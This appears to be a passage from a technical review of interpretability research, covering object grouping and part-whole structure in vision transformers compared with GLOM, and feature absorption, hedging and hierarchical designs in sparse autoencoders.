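*Objects as Addresses* defines a patch's attention address as the average position of the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. For example, a patch that divides its attention equally between columns 3 and 5 of one row has an address in column 4. Patches on the same individual tend to share an address even when they look different. In photographs of several people, addresses in one DINOv2 head distinguished a head and torso from the same person from a head and torso from different people with an AUC of 0.935.

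The study traced these addresses to the queries. It averaged the head's keys at each position over many images, and found that a quadratic function of row r and column c accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in these averages. A query's dot product with such a key is, apart from a constant,

αr + βc + γr² + δc² + εrc,

so five numbers describe the region that a query favours. Clustering patches by these five numbers separated individuals of one category with a score of 0.615, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Clustering the final embeddings scored 0.289. Editing the five numbers also moved the head's attention towards another individual, so the head does depend on them.

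This is the nearest thing in an ordinary transformer to Hinton's shared vectors, but it has two shortcomings as an aid to interpretation. The researchers needed outlined images to find the right head, and the shared numbers encode where to attend, whereas GLOM's object vector would also describe the object.

### Does the model use the grouping?

Li and colleagues used their probe to extract the part of each embedding that carries the same-object signal, at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. In one experiment they shuffled this part among the patches of an image. In another they replaced it, for every patch of an object, with the object's average, using the correct outlines. They then retrained simple classifiers to mark out regions of each category (semantic segmentation) and individual objects (instance segmentation). The scores measure how well the marked regions overlap the true ones:

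| Change to the signal | Categories (%) | Individual objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 35.1 |
| Shuffled among patches | 39.2 | 28.2 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.9 | 36.4 |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6 | 37.0 |

Shuffling also raised the model's own training loss from 0.618 to 0.675. However, shuffling any component of similar size might raise the loss somewhat, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established a causal link between the grouping and performance. The signal's correlation with attention in the next layer was modest, between 0.16 and 0.20 in the layers they plotted.

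The last row of the table shows the effect of creating an island by hand, by giving every patch of an object the same vector. This made individual objects slightly easier to tell apart and categories slightly harder. The gain of 1.9 points is small, given that the replacement used the correct outlines.

### How far does the signal reach?

Two patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without ever linking distant ones. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's output for two patches of the same object depends on d, the number of patches between them. The probability it gave to "same object" fell with distance and then levelled off:

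P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c.

The length λ sets how quickly the signal fades, and c is the floor it fades to. For DINOv3 on COCO, another collection of outlined photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43, so the part above the floor halves about every 3.8 patches. The average probability was 0.69 for the nearest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

The distance between two patches mattered much more than the size of the object. In ADE20K, pairs three to six patches apart averaged 0.66 or 0.67 whether the object covered 8 patches or more than 64. Large objects contain more distant pairs, so the probe recognised only 61.6 per cent of same-object pairs on objects of 64 patches or more, compared with 97.5 per cent on objects of two to four patches.

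A signal that fades like this doesn't form clean islands. The probe would link each patch on the side of a long bus to its neighbours, but would often fail to link the front of the bus to the back. The row of gradually turning vectors described earlier had the same problem.

Some of the decay Singal found may come from the probes. Singal attributed it to the model's representation because three kinds of probe showed it, but all three learned from randomly drawn pairs, in which closeness is a strong clue. In *Objects as Addresses*, closeness alone gave an AUC of 0.79 for pairs of the same category before the distances were matched. Embeddings also encode position, so any of the probes could have learned to favour nearby patches, just as syntax probes seem to favour adjacent words. Adeli and colleagues trained their readout on distance-matched pairs and still reached 91.9 per cent with DINOv3,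 though many of those pairs probably differed in category as well. Retraining Singal's probes on distance-matched pairs would show how much of the decay comes from the model. Singal lists positional encoding and the shapes of objects in the training data among the possible causes, and finds some decay unsurprising because nearby patches look alike.

The floor is the more surprising part of the formula. A probability of 0.43 means little without the probability for distant patches on different objects to compare it with. As evidence that the floor carries information, Singal points out that it seems to vary with the object's category.

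### Two objects of one kind

The probe correctly separated two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points less often than two objects of different classes. The gap remained when Singal matched the pairs for distance or size. A simple threshold on embedding similarity had a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so the probe relies on category more than similarity alone would predict. On COCO, the probe's gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches.

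Li and colleagues traced how this confusion develops across the layers of DINOv2-Large, using an image they made of two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers, the probe linked patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers, it separated the cars, including the identical ones. In the later layers, it increasingly treated all the cars as one object. A separate probe for each patch's coordinates also became less accurate late in the network. Two identical cars differ only in position, so a model that discards position can't tell them apart.

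The loss is only partial. *Objects as Addresses* put exact copies of a zebra in one scene and tested smaller versions of DINOv2 and DINOv3. In layer 10 of 12, it found heads that gave each copy its own address. When one copy moved, its address moved with it, and the other copy's address hardly changed.

In GLOM, two identical cars should remain separate islands, like the two similar faces described earlier. But in DINOv2's embeddings, information about the category gradually replaces information about the individual object.

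### Parts of an object

ADE20K also has outlines for some parts, such as the handle of a mug. Singal paired patches on a part with patches on its whole, and found that the probe grouped them as often as it grouped two patches within the whole, and far more often than patches on unrelated objects. This sounds like a part-whole hierarchy, but GLOM would need to give a different answer at each level:

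| Pair of patches | GLOM, object level | GLOM, part level | Same-object probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on the body of a mug | Same | Same | Usually same |
| One on the handle, one on the body | Same | Different | Same, equally often |
| One on the mug, one on a lamp | Different | Different | Usually different |

The probe's answers necessarily match only the object level, because its training labels came from the outlines of whole objects. A good probe would learn to ignore the border between the handle and the body. The result shows that patches from different parts are still grouped as one object, but not whether the embeddings also record the parts separately.

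Clustering can produce parts from the same embeddings. *Segment Anything without Supervision* (2024) finds an object with an older version of DINO and merges similar patches within it step by step. Its successor, *UnSAMv2* (2025), describes the merging as a series of cut-offs on the cosine similarity between neighbouring patches. For example, two patches on a wheel might have a similarity of 0.9, the wheel and the door next to it 0.7, and the door and the road 0.3. A cut-off of 0.8 separates the wheel from the door, and a cut-off of 0.5 joins them into a car but leaves out the road.

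The resulting regions always nest, even if the vectors are random, because lowering the cut-off can only join regions that were separate. Nesting therefore doesn't show that the regions match real parts, and the evidence that they do is mixed. According to *Unsupervised Part Discovery via Descriptor-Based Masked Image Restoration with Optimized Constraints* (2025), parts are much harder to discover than whole objects because the features of different parts are very similar. Rawlekar and Gupta (2026), in *Complementing DINO Features with Image Structure for Part Discovery*, examined more than 26,000 patches and found that those on the border between two parts were harder to assign to either. Adding edges from ordinary image segmentation made the parts more accurate, without any training. GLOM might have the same trouble with these patches, since each location can belong to only one thing at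 each level.

In a harder test, a model must find parts and attach them to the right objects in cluttered scenes. In *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) built two-level models on frozen DINOv2 embeddings. The models used vectors called slots, which compete for patches, and located at most 2.2 per cent of the labelled parts. The slots may be partly responsible for this low figure, but parts are clearly not easy to find in the embeddings.

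### Do layers act as levels?

A transformer could also keep its levels in different layers, with parts in earlier ones and wholes in later ones. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) looked for this kind of order in a 12-layer transformer trained on image labels. Separate linear probes predicted whether a patch contained a boundary and how far its surface was from the camera. The probes predicted boundaries best at layer 5 and distance best at layer 8. In the middle layers, boundary probes did much worse on an untrained copy of the network. Both properties were harder to predict at the last layer, where boundary probes did barely better on the trained network than on the untrained copy.

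Sanghavi calls this a spatial hierarchy, but the order is less clear than the two peaks suggest. The average error in distance was about 87 centimetres at both layer 5 and layer 8, and a second measure of error differed by less than 1 per cent. The finding that boundaries become readable early is better supported, because most of the improvement came in the first three layers.

*DINOv3* (2025) reports that in a much larger model, tasks involving geometry, such as estimating distance and tracking objects, work best around layer 32, while classification and region labelling keep improving through the layers. Together with the result for the identical cars, this suggests that spatial detail tends to give way to categories in the later layers. But this sequence isn't a hierarchy of parts and wholes, because the properties aren't parts of one another, as an edge isn't part of a distance.

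*Teaching Matters* (2022) compared how vision transformers represent parts and wholes. It averaged the embeddings within each labelled object or part, clustered the averages, and measured how often the members of a cluster had the same label. The clusters were purest around layers 9 to 11 for both objects and parts. If successive layers represented successive levels of the part-whole hierarchy, parts should have peaked earlier. The type of training seems to matter more than the layer. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Pretraining with Part-Aware Representation Learning* (2023), a model trained on labels represented objects better, while several self-supervised models represented parts better.

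The layer at which to look for whole objects also differs between models. Singal found the clearest distance decay in the first quarter of DINOv3 and the last third of DINOv2, but examined only four layers of each model.

### Islands in a video transformer

*On Occlusions in Video Action Detection* (Modi, Vineet and Rawat, 2024) gives the most direct report of GLOM's islands in a trained transformer. Its model combines a transformer with two layers of capsules to locate people in videos and classify their actions. The researchers treated each of the transformer's output embeddings as a GLOM vector, reduced it to three numbers, and displayed the numbers as a colour. People appeared as patches of nearly uniform colour, and so did objects that blocked the view of them, although nobody had labelled those objects for the model.

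This supports the idea that islands can form without GLOM's special attention or training, but the only evidence is a set of pictures. The researchers made them with t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together and often makes clusters look tighter and more separate than they are. They did not measure how well the colours matched object outlines, or compare the pictures with ones from an untrained network. The pictures also show only one set of embeddings, so they can reveal only one level.

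Rawat and Modi went on to build a system that relied on a transformer's inner layers to supply the other levels. They now write that the assumption that these layers naturally encode part-whole hierarchies "quickly proved to be wrong". They report no experiment to support this, and they are proposing a replacement, so it is a report of experience rather than a result. Still, they had every reason to want the assumption to hold, because their earlier system relied on it. They also describe the vectors of different wholes becoming identical in higher layers, which resembles what happened to the identical cars.

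### From pairs to a tree

A same-object probe produces a table of probabilities, one for each pair of patches. A person can often tell from this table which patches belong to one object, especially when they are close together and the other objects are of different kinds. But the table doesn't identify the object, and it may not define any islands, because a patch can match two others that don't match each other.

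The people who drew the outlines determined the level of the grouping. They chose to count a mug as an object and its handle as a part, and the probe learned their choice. GLOM might divide the mug differently, and a person could discover that.

A second probe, trained on the outlines of parts, would make the comparison with GLOM fairer. If the two probes used separate directions of the same embeddings, and patches matched as belonging to the same part were almost always matched as belonging to the same object, those directions would work much like two of GLOM's levels. The probes would also have to work on kinds of object that neither saw in training, because otherwise they might have learned the hierarchy from the labels.

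## Why do sparse autoencoders lose general concepts?

A probe can find only the hierarchy that its training labels describe. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it might reveal which categories a model has learned, from general ones such as "animal" to specific ones such as "dog". But the standard training objective rewards an SAE for encoding general concepts within the entries for specific ones. The entry that seems to represent the general concept then fails to activate in some cases where that concept is present.

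### How an autoencoder builds its dictionary

An encoder turns an embedding x into a long list of activations f, and a decoder turns f back into an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each activation belongs to one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction. Apart from the constant vector b_dec, the reconstruction x̂ is therefore a sum of directions, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

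‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i

over many embeddings from a frozen model. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, adds a cost for all activation and so pushes most activations to zero. Trainers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve its activations and double its directions, which would reduce the penalty without changing the output.

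The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations that remain, which makes the reconstruction less accurate. A TopK autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the *k* largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) used eight autoencoders for GPT-2. They ranged from 768 latents, equal to the embedding's dimension, to 98,304, but each used only about 35 to 44 latents per token on average.

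Training doesn't assign meanings to an autoencoder's latents, so researchers label them afterwards. A researcher or a language model can read the passages on which a latent is most active and look for a common theme. In *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for autoencoders (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a language model describes a latent based on passages that activate it, then uses the description to predict which of a new set of passages will activate the latent. The latent's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

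Automatic labels for latents can be badly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) describes a latent that identified Italian subjects with an AUC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

The finished dictionary is a flat list. The loss ignores the order of the latents and has no term that connects "dog" with "animal". Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tree SAE* that standard autoencoders treat features as an independent set. Anyone who wants a hierarchy has to infer it from the list after training.

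### Bigger dictionaries split concepts

A small autoencoder may have a single latent for mathematics, while a larger one has separate latents for algebra and geometry. Researchers call this feature splitting. In an early example from Anthropic, a smaller autoencoder had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. A larger autoencoder had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

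Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a similar split in an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One latent fired on tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They scored each probe by F1, which is high only if the probe catches most of the right tokens and few wrong ones. They counted a split if adding one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

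Splitting does little harm by itself, because the two latents for "L" are both easy to recognise and together cover the general concept. Problems arise when the general latent remains but no longer covers everything its label suggests.

### Why a specific latent takes over

Suppose 100 inputs show animals and 30 of these are dogs. Let **a** be the model's direction for "animal" and **d** its direction for whatever distinguishes dogs from other animals. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. Ignoring everything else in the embedding, a dog gives **a** + **d** and any other animal gives **a**. Two autoencoders can reconstruct all 100 inputs perfectly:

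| | Faithful code | Absorbing code |
|---|---|---|
| Animal latent fires on | All 100 animals | The 70 that aren't dogs |
| Dog latent fires on | 30 dogs | 30 dogs |
| Direction of the dog latent | **d** | **a** + **d** |
| Output for a dog | **a** + **d** | **a** + **d** |
| Latents activated in total | 130 | 100 |

The absorbing code is just as accurate and uses fewer activations, so training favors it. Its dog latent also supplies the animal direction, so its animal latent fires only on the 70 per cent of animals that are not dogs. The encoder can keep the animal latent off for dogs by taking the input's dot product with **a** − **d** instead of **a**. For a dog, (**a** − **d**)·(**a** + **d**) = 1 − 1 = 0, so the latent does not fire. For any other animal, the result is still 1.

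Training can get there gradually. Chanin and colleagues consider a dog latent that carries a share δ of the animal direction, while the animal latent's activation on dogs falls to 1 − δ. In this example the total activation is

30 × (2 − δ) + 70 = 130 − 30δ,

so every increase in δ lowers the penalty, all the way to full absorption at δ = 1. Their proof leaves out the rule that directions must have length 1. Under that rule the dog latent has to fire at √2 to produce **a** + **d**, and the total is 70 + 30√2, or about 112. That is still well below 130. A TopK autoencoder has a similar incentive, because a dog now uses one of its *k* places instead of two and leaves the other free for something else.

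Adding latents for specific concepts makes the loss of general ones worse. If 25 of the animals are cats and 20 are horses, and cats and horses each have their own latent, the animal latent may fire only on the remaining 25 animals, which have no separate latents. Sparsity is a poor substitute for brevity here, because the hierarchical code for animals and birds described earlier was shorter even though it activated more latents.

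### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues first checked the argument on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, an autoencoder with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one feature, the specific one, occur only when another, the general one, was present. The latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the two unrelated latents did not change.

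To test a real model, the researchers needed a general concept whose correct answers they could look up, so they chose the first letters of words. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and had it complete the same sentence for a new word. They then trained a linear probe to read the first letter from that word's embedding, and compared the probe with the latent that best matched it. Latents varied widely in how well they tracked the letters, but no autoencoder did as well as the probe.

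One latent in layer 3 appeared to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It fired on most words that begin with S, but on "short" a latent for that specific word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as well aligned with the probe's "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of that direction. Setting it to zero reduced the model's preference for "S" far more than removing any other latent did. Removing it no longer had a significant effect when the researchers first took the "starts with S" part out of its direction. The "short" latent therefore supplied the first-letter information in place of the general latent, and the model used that information to answer.

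They counted a case as absorption only if the main latents for a letter did not activate at all, the probe still identified the letter correctly, and one other latent clearly accounted for the effect. By this measure, absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it became more common as dictionaries grew wider and sparser. The count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where several latents produce the effect together or the general latent only weakens. The measure also can't detect absorption after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the information about the letter to the position where it will answer.

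The usual way of inspecting latents would probably not reveal the gap. A judge that tests the label "animals" on a mix of random passages and passages that activate the latent will rarely see a dog, so the label can score almost perfectly even if the latent misses 30 per cent of animals. In *SAEBench*, label scores generally rose with dictionary size while absorption got worse. The gaps matter most when someone uses a latent as an alarm, because a latent for deception could activate on most kinds of deception but miss one that has its own latent.

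Edits made through latents can also be unreliable. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter that the model reported by turning off the latent for the true letter and turning on the latent for another. In the best cases this worked well on average, but it worked completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, although it may not be the only cause.

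Later work has mostly strengthened the result. Karvonen and colleagues widened the measure to include partial and shared absorption, and tested more than 200 autoencoders with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Absorption worsened with size in every design, though only slightly in Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones.

First letters are also an odd test of general concepts, because a word's spelling fixes its first letter and words that start with S have nothing else in common. But in 2026, Grandien and colleagues found that absorption also systematically damaged the hierarchies in autoencoders trained on images, where the concepts were more like "tennis" and "tennis racket".

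### A small dictionary mixes concepts

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that using a smaller dictionary to reduce absorption causes the opposite problem. When an autoencoder has too few latents for two correlated features, it mixes parts of both into one latent.

Take the same 100 animals and 30 dogs, but allow only one latent, which reads and writes along a single direction. If that direction is **a**, the latent reproduces the 70 other animals exactly and misses **d** on every dog, for a total squared error of 30. Turning the direction towards **d** by an angle θ changes the total to

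70 sin²θ + 30 (1 − sin 2θ),

which is smallest at about 20 degrees, where the error is 18.9. The best single latent therefore has the direction 0.94**a** + 0.35**d**. It fires on all animals, as a general latent should, but it reconstructs a cat as 0.88**a** + 0.33**d**, which is partly a dog.

Hedging is caused by the reconstruction error. In a hierarchy, a stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it contains some "dog". Hedging can also occur without a hierarchy if features are correlated. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one picks up a negative amount of the other.

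To measure hedging in language models, the researchers trained an autoencoder, then continued training one copy with 64 added latents and another without them. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the concepts that the new latents represent. The old latents' directions did change along the new ones, by more than random directions would explain. The effect was largest in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it remained above zero even with 65,536. One added latent fired on style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most of that concept fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets.

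Changing the size of the dictionary therefore reduces one fault but worsens the other, and a real dictionary can have both, since it may be too narrow for rare concepts while it absorbs common ones. The largest model tested had two billion parameters, and nobody has shown how much hedging contributes to poor results in practice. In 2026 Chanin found that two of the benchmark scores in the hedging study were unreliable, but the measurement with added latents doesn't use those scores.

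### No dictionary has the right units

Both faults would matter less if some dictionary contained the model's real units of meaning. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They tested for completeness and atomicity.

To test whether a smaller autoencoder was complete, researchers inserted latents from a larger one into it. Reconstruction usually improved when a latent was new, and usually got worse when it only repeated what the smaller autoencoder already represented, because the output then contained the same information twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one GPT-2 autoencoder, 657 had no close match in an autoencoder half the size. One of them fired on "make sure", a phrase the smaller autoencoder had missed altogether, so its errors did not come only from grouping concepts too coarsely.

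To test whether latents are atomic, a second autoencoder was trained on the directions of the first. It described 49,152 latents with 2,304 "meta-latents", using about four for each. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents including scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

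The sparsity pressure that causes absorption can also produce such compounds. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes separately with six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, is sparser because only one fires per object. But it has no latent for "blue", whereas absorption would leave a "blue" latent that fails to fire on some blue objects.

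The evidence that large dictionaries are incomplete or full of compounds is fairly strong for the autoencoders in the study. The breakdown into meta-latents is rough, because it accounts for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions and the meta-latents might break down further. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models, and they don't claim that canonical units can't exist.

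Little had improved by October 2026, when *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) still reported latents with several hidden meanings and latents that duplicate one another. On the remaining property, uniqueness, it cites *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*.

### Recovering a tree from the list

A researcher could still try to work out the hierarchy afterwards. The usual test links two latents as parent and child if the parent is active on nearly all the inputs that activate the child. A version of this test produced the CLIP hierarchy described earlier.

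The test misses parent-child pairs when absorption occurs. In the absorbing code above, the animal latent is never active on a dog, so the test gives the pair a score of zero, as it would for two unrelated concepts. It can also link unrelated latents. Cao and colleagues found one latent that fired on about a fifth of all tokens and had no clear meaning, yet the test counted it as the parent of most of the others. The test also counted a latent for time words, such as "today" and "morning", as the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent fired very weakly on political words.

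They therefore add a second condition, that the directions of both latents should point towards the child's concept. This can also catch absorbed pairs, since an absorbing dog latent contains the animal direction. In the worked example, the cosine between the two latents' directions rises from 0 to 0.71. But the cosine may be much lower in a real model. The latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with "starts with S". The condition also requires the child's true direction, which Cao and colleagues find by training a linear probe.

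### Plain probes usually do better

Kantamneni and colleagues tested what an autoencoder adds when researchers need a probe anyway. They used 113 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran the tests on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B. They picked the autoencoder latents whose average activation differed most between the two answers, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a linear classifier on those. They compared this classifier with five ordinary methods that used the embeddings directly.

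They tested whether adding the autoencoder to the set of ordinary methods improved results. For each question, they chose the method that did best on held-back examples, then scored it on new ones. With plenty of data, the autoencoder was chosen for 14 of the 113 questions, but including it slightly lowered the average score. It gave no overall advantage when examples were few or unbalanced. In direct comparisons, it also did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong, and often when the new examples differed in kind from the old.

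A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" failed to generalize across languages. It detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the latent didn't fire on the French phrase at all. A separate French latent may have absorbed the concept, or the model's representation of a living room may depend partly on the language. The study didn't distinguish between these explanations, but the label is too broad in either case.

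An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for autoencoders, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that this came from using a single dataset and a weak comparison. In their own tests, autoencoders beat ordinary probes on only 2.2 per cent of datasets when both used just the last token. That figure rose to 19.6 per cent when the autoencoders could use every token, then fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could too.

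The autoencoder's one notable success was on a well-known collection of sentences labelled for grammar, where a majority vote of three language models differed from a quarter of the labels. On the disputed sentences, a single latent that fires on ungrammatical text matched the vote much more often than a probe trained on the original labels did, presumably because the latent was not trained on the labellers' mistakes. Over all the sentences, though, the latent and the probe were about equally accurate, and the probe could also help people find the bad labels.

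Karvonen and colleagues likewise note that ordinary methods beat autoencoders on several of their tasks. A single latent is much better than a single coordinate of the embedding, but a probe can use all the coordinates at once.

### What autoencoders are still good for

Defenders of autoencoders can fairly object that comparing classifiers is the wrong test. Training a probe requires labelled examples of a concept chosen in advance, but an autoencoder can reveal concepts nobody was looking for. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* cites a position paper titled *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns*. Kantamneni and colleagues partly agree, saying that their results aren't a wholesale criticism of autoencoders and that even a model's true features might help a probe only slightly. They also cite cases where autoencoders proved useful, such as finding and removing bias in a classifier.

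Researchers were still using sparse autoencoders in 2026. That June, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. Other researchers have changed how they judge interpretability methods. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, an author of three of the studies above, described his team's move towards tasks that can be tested on current models and that matter for safety. The comparison between autoencoders and probes was a test of this sort.

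Better autoencoders could change this conclusion, but researchers may struggle to recognise them. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six of the scores in *SAEBench*. With some settings, two of them fell as training went on, as if training made the autoencoder worse. When he compared four close variants of one design, the best variant on many of the scores changed with the random seed. The most reliable score was the one based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets. Chanin left out the absorption score because it measures one particular fault, not general quality.

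Autoencoders and probes work best in sequence for studying a model's categories. An autoencoder can suggest that the model represents living rooms or animals, and a probe trained on varied examples, including French sentences and dogs, can then test how far the concept extends. This loses some of the appeal of working without labels, because a person has to think of the exceptions.

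## Do autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy do better?

Nothing in a standard autoencoder's training keeps its "animal" latent active on dogs if its "dog" latent can supply the animal direction too. Several designs published since 2025 try to prevent this problem, called absorption. Some train general latents to reconstruct embeddings without help from specific ones. Others let a specific latent fire only when a general one does. Most of these designs reduce absorption, but that doesn't guarantee a hierarchy that makes sense. In the broadest comparison so far, an ordinary autoencoder already contained sensible groups of concepts, only one design went much beyond two levels, and the design with the strictest hierarchy had the least meaningful one.

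### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains smaller autoencoders. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, nest them by dictionary size. Their main model has 65,536 latents, but the first 2,048 must also reconstruct the embedding alone, and so must the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. Apart from a term that revives silent latents, the loss adds up the errors at every size:

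loss = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²,

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents.

In the earlier example of 100 animals, 30 of them dogs, suppose the animal latent, with direction **a**, is in the inner dictionary and the dog latent is outside it. With both latents, the faithful and absorbing codes still reconstruct every animal perfectly. With the animal latent alone, the faithful code reconstructs each dog, **a** + **d**, as **a**, for a total squared error of 30. The absorbing code outputs nothing for a dog, so its total squared error is 60. Absorption still saves some activity, but it now increases the inner dictionary's reconstruction error.

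The inner dictionary is also small, so some hedging returns. Tilting the animal latent about 12 degrees towards **d** lowers the total error from 30 to 23.8, but the latent then adds a little "dog" to the reconstruction of every cat.

On artificial data with a known tree of features, Bussmann and colleagues found that latents for parent features stayed active alongside those for their children in a Matryoshka autoencoder but not in a standard one. In a small model trained on children's stories, an autoencoder with 300 latents had one that fired on female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general one no longer fired on it. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and its general latent for female words had no such gaps.

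On Gemma-2-2B, in the test of words' first letters, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka and 0.49 for BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents. Both had an average of 40 active. Matryoshka's drawbacks were modest, as it explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72 and took about 50 per cent longer to train. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that useful latents in a nested dictionary may not recur from one training run to the next.

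### Nested sparsity

*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) nests by the number of active latents instead. For each image, the autoencoder must reconstruct the embedding from the few strongest latents, then from twice as many, and so on up to the whole dictionary. A latent's rank therefore depends on the image. A "tennis" latent might rank first for a picture of a match and tenth for a picture of a sports shop. Absorption helps reconstruction when few latents can be active, so the levels that allow many should reduce its overall benefit.

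Zaigrajew and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.99 between CLIP's embeddings and the reconstructions, with about 80 per cent of latents inactive. In the version that favours small numbers of latents, 83 per cent of the 6,144 latents are inactive on a typical image, which still leaves about 1,050 active, more than the 768 numbers in the embedding itself.

In a test for hierarchy, reconstruction kept improving as latents were added in order of strength. This is evidence that the order is useful, but unrelated concepts sorted by strength could produce the same result.

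### Explaining what is left over

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) changes how the encoder chooses latents. Its MP-SAE uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks one latent at a time. The algorithm finds the latent whose direction best matches the embedding, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on the remainder.

Suppose an image of a tennis racket has the embedding (2, 1), and the dictionary contains tennis = (1, 0) and racket = (0, 1). The dot products are 2 and 1, so the encoder picks tennis first. Subtracting 2 × tennis leaves (0, 1), which is exactly racket. Each remainder is perpendicular to the direction just removed, so extra steps cannot make the reconstruction worse.

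This favours dictionaries in which general and specific concepts have perpendicular directions, the geometry that Park and colleagues reported. But nested sets of random words have that geometry too, so the geometry is a weak reason to expect MP-SAE to find real hierarchies.

Costa and colleagues tested the design on artificial data with 20 concepts. Eleven were at the top level, and three of those had three children each. Ordinary autoencoders absorbed the parents. Matryoshka kept parents and children apart but gave siblings directions that pointed partly away from each other. Hedging would explain this, because a general latent that points partly towards both dogs and cats forces the dog latent to subtract some "cat". MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure unless siblings overlapped strongly. It also reconstructed the embeddings of four vision models better than the alternatives with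 the same number of active latents. The researchers stress that they were testing what a different assumption about the embeddings would reveal, not proposing a "superior" architecture.

### Parents that switch on their children

None of these designs records which latent is the parent of which. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, build the links in. Their H-SAE gives every general latent its own small dictionary of specific ones, and reconstructs an embedding as

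x̂ = Σ_j ( z_j d_j + U_j S_j(V_j x) ),

where the sum runs over only the strongest general latents. For a general latent j such as "tennis", z_j is its activation and d_j its direction. The matrix V_j compresses the embedding to a few numbers. S_j is a small autoencoder that keeps one specific latent active, such as "racket", and the matrix U_j returns its output to the original size. If "tennis" is not among the strongest general latents, its whole term disappears, so "racket" can't fire without it. The loss also includes a tenth of the error that the general latents make by themselves, which discourages them from acting as mere switches.

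Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion Gemma-2-2B embeddings of Wikipedia text. The H-SAEs reconstructed the embeddings better than TopK autoencoders and showed less absorption of first letters. Their latents also depended less on the language of the text. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages and compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each passage. The English and French versions shared about 3.8 of the eight in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the TopK autoencoder.

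The evidence for the hierarchy itself consists of examples. A general latent for marriage had specific latents for divorce and engagement. A general latent for the Bay Area had a specific latent for Stanford, which is a place within the area rather than a type of it. The gate requires only that the two latents fire together, so it can't distinguish one kind of hierarchy from another.

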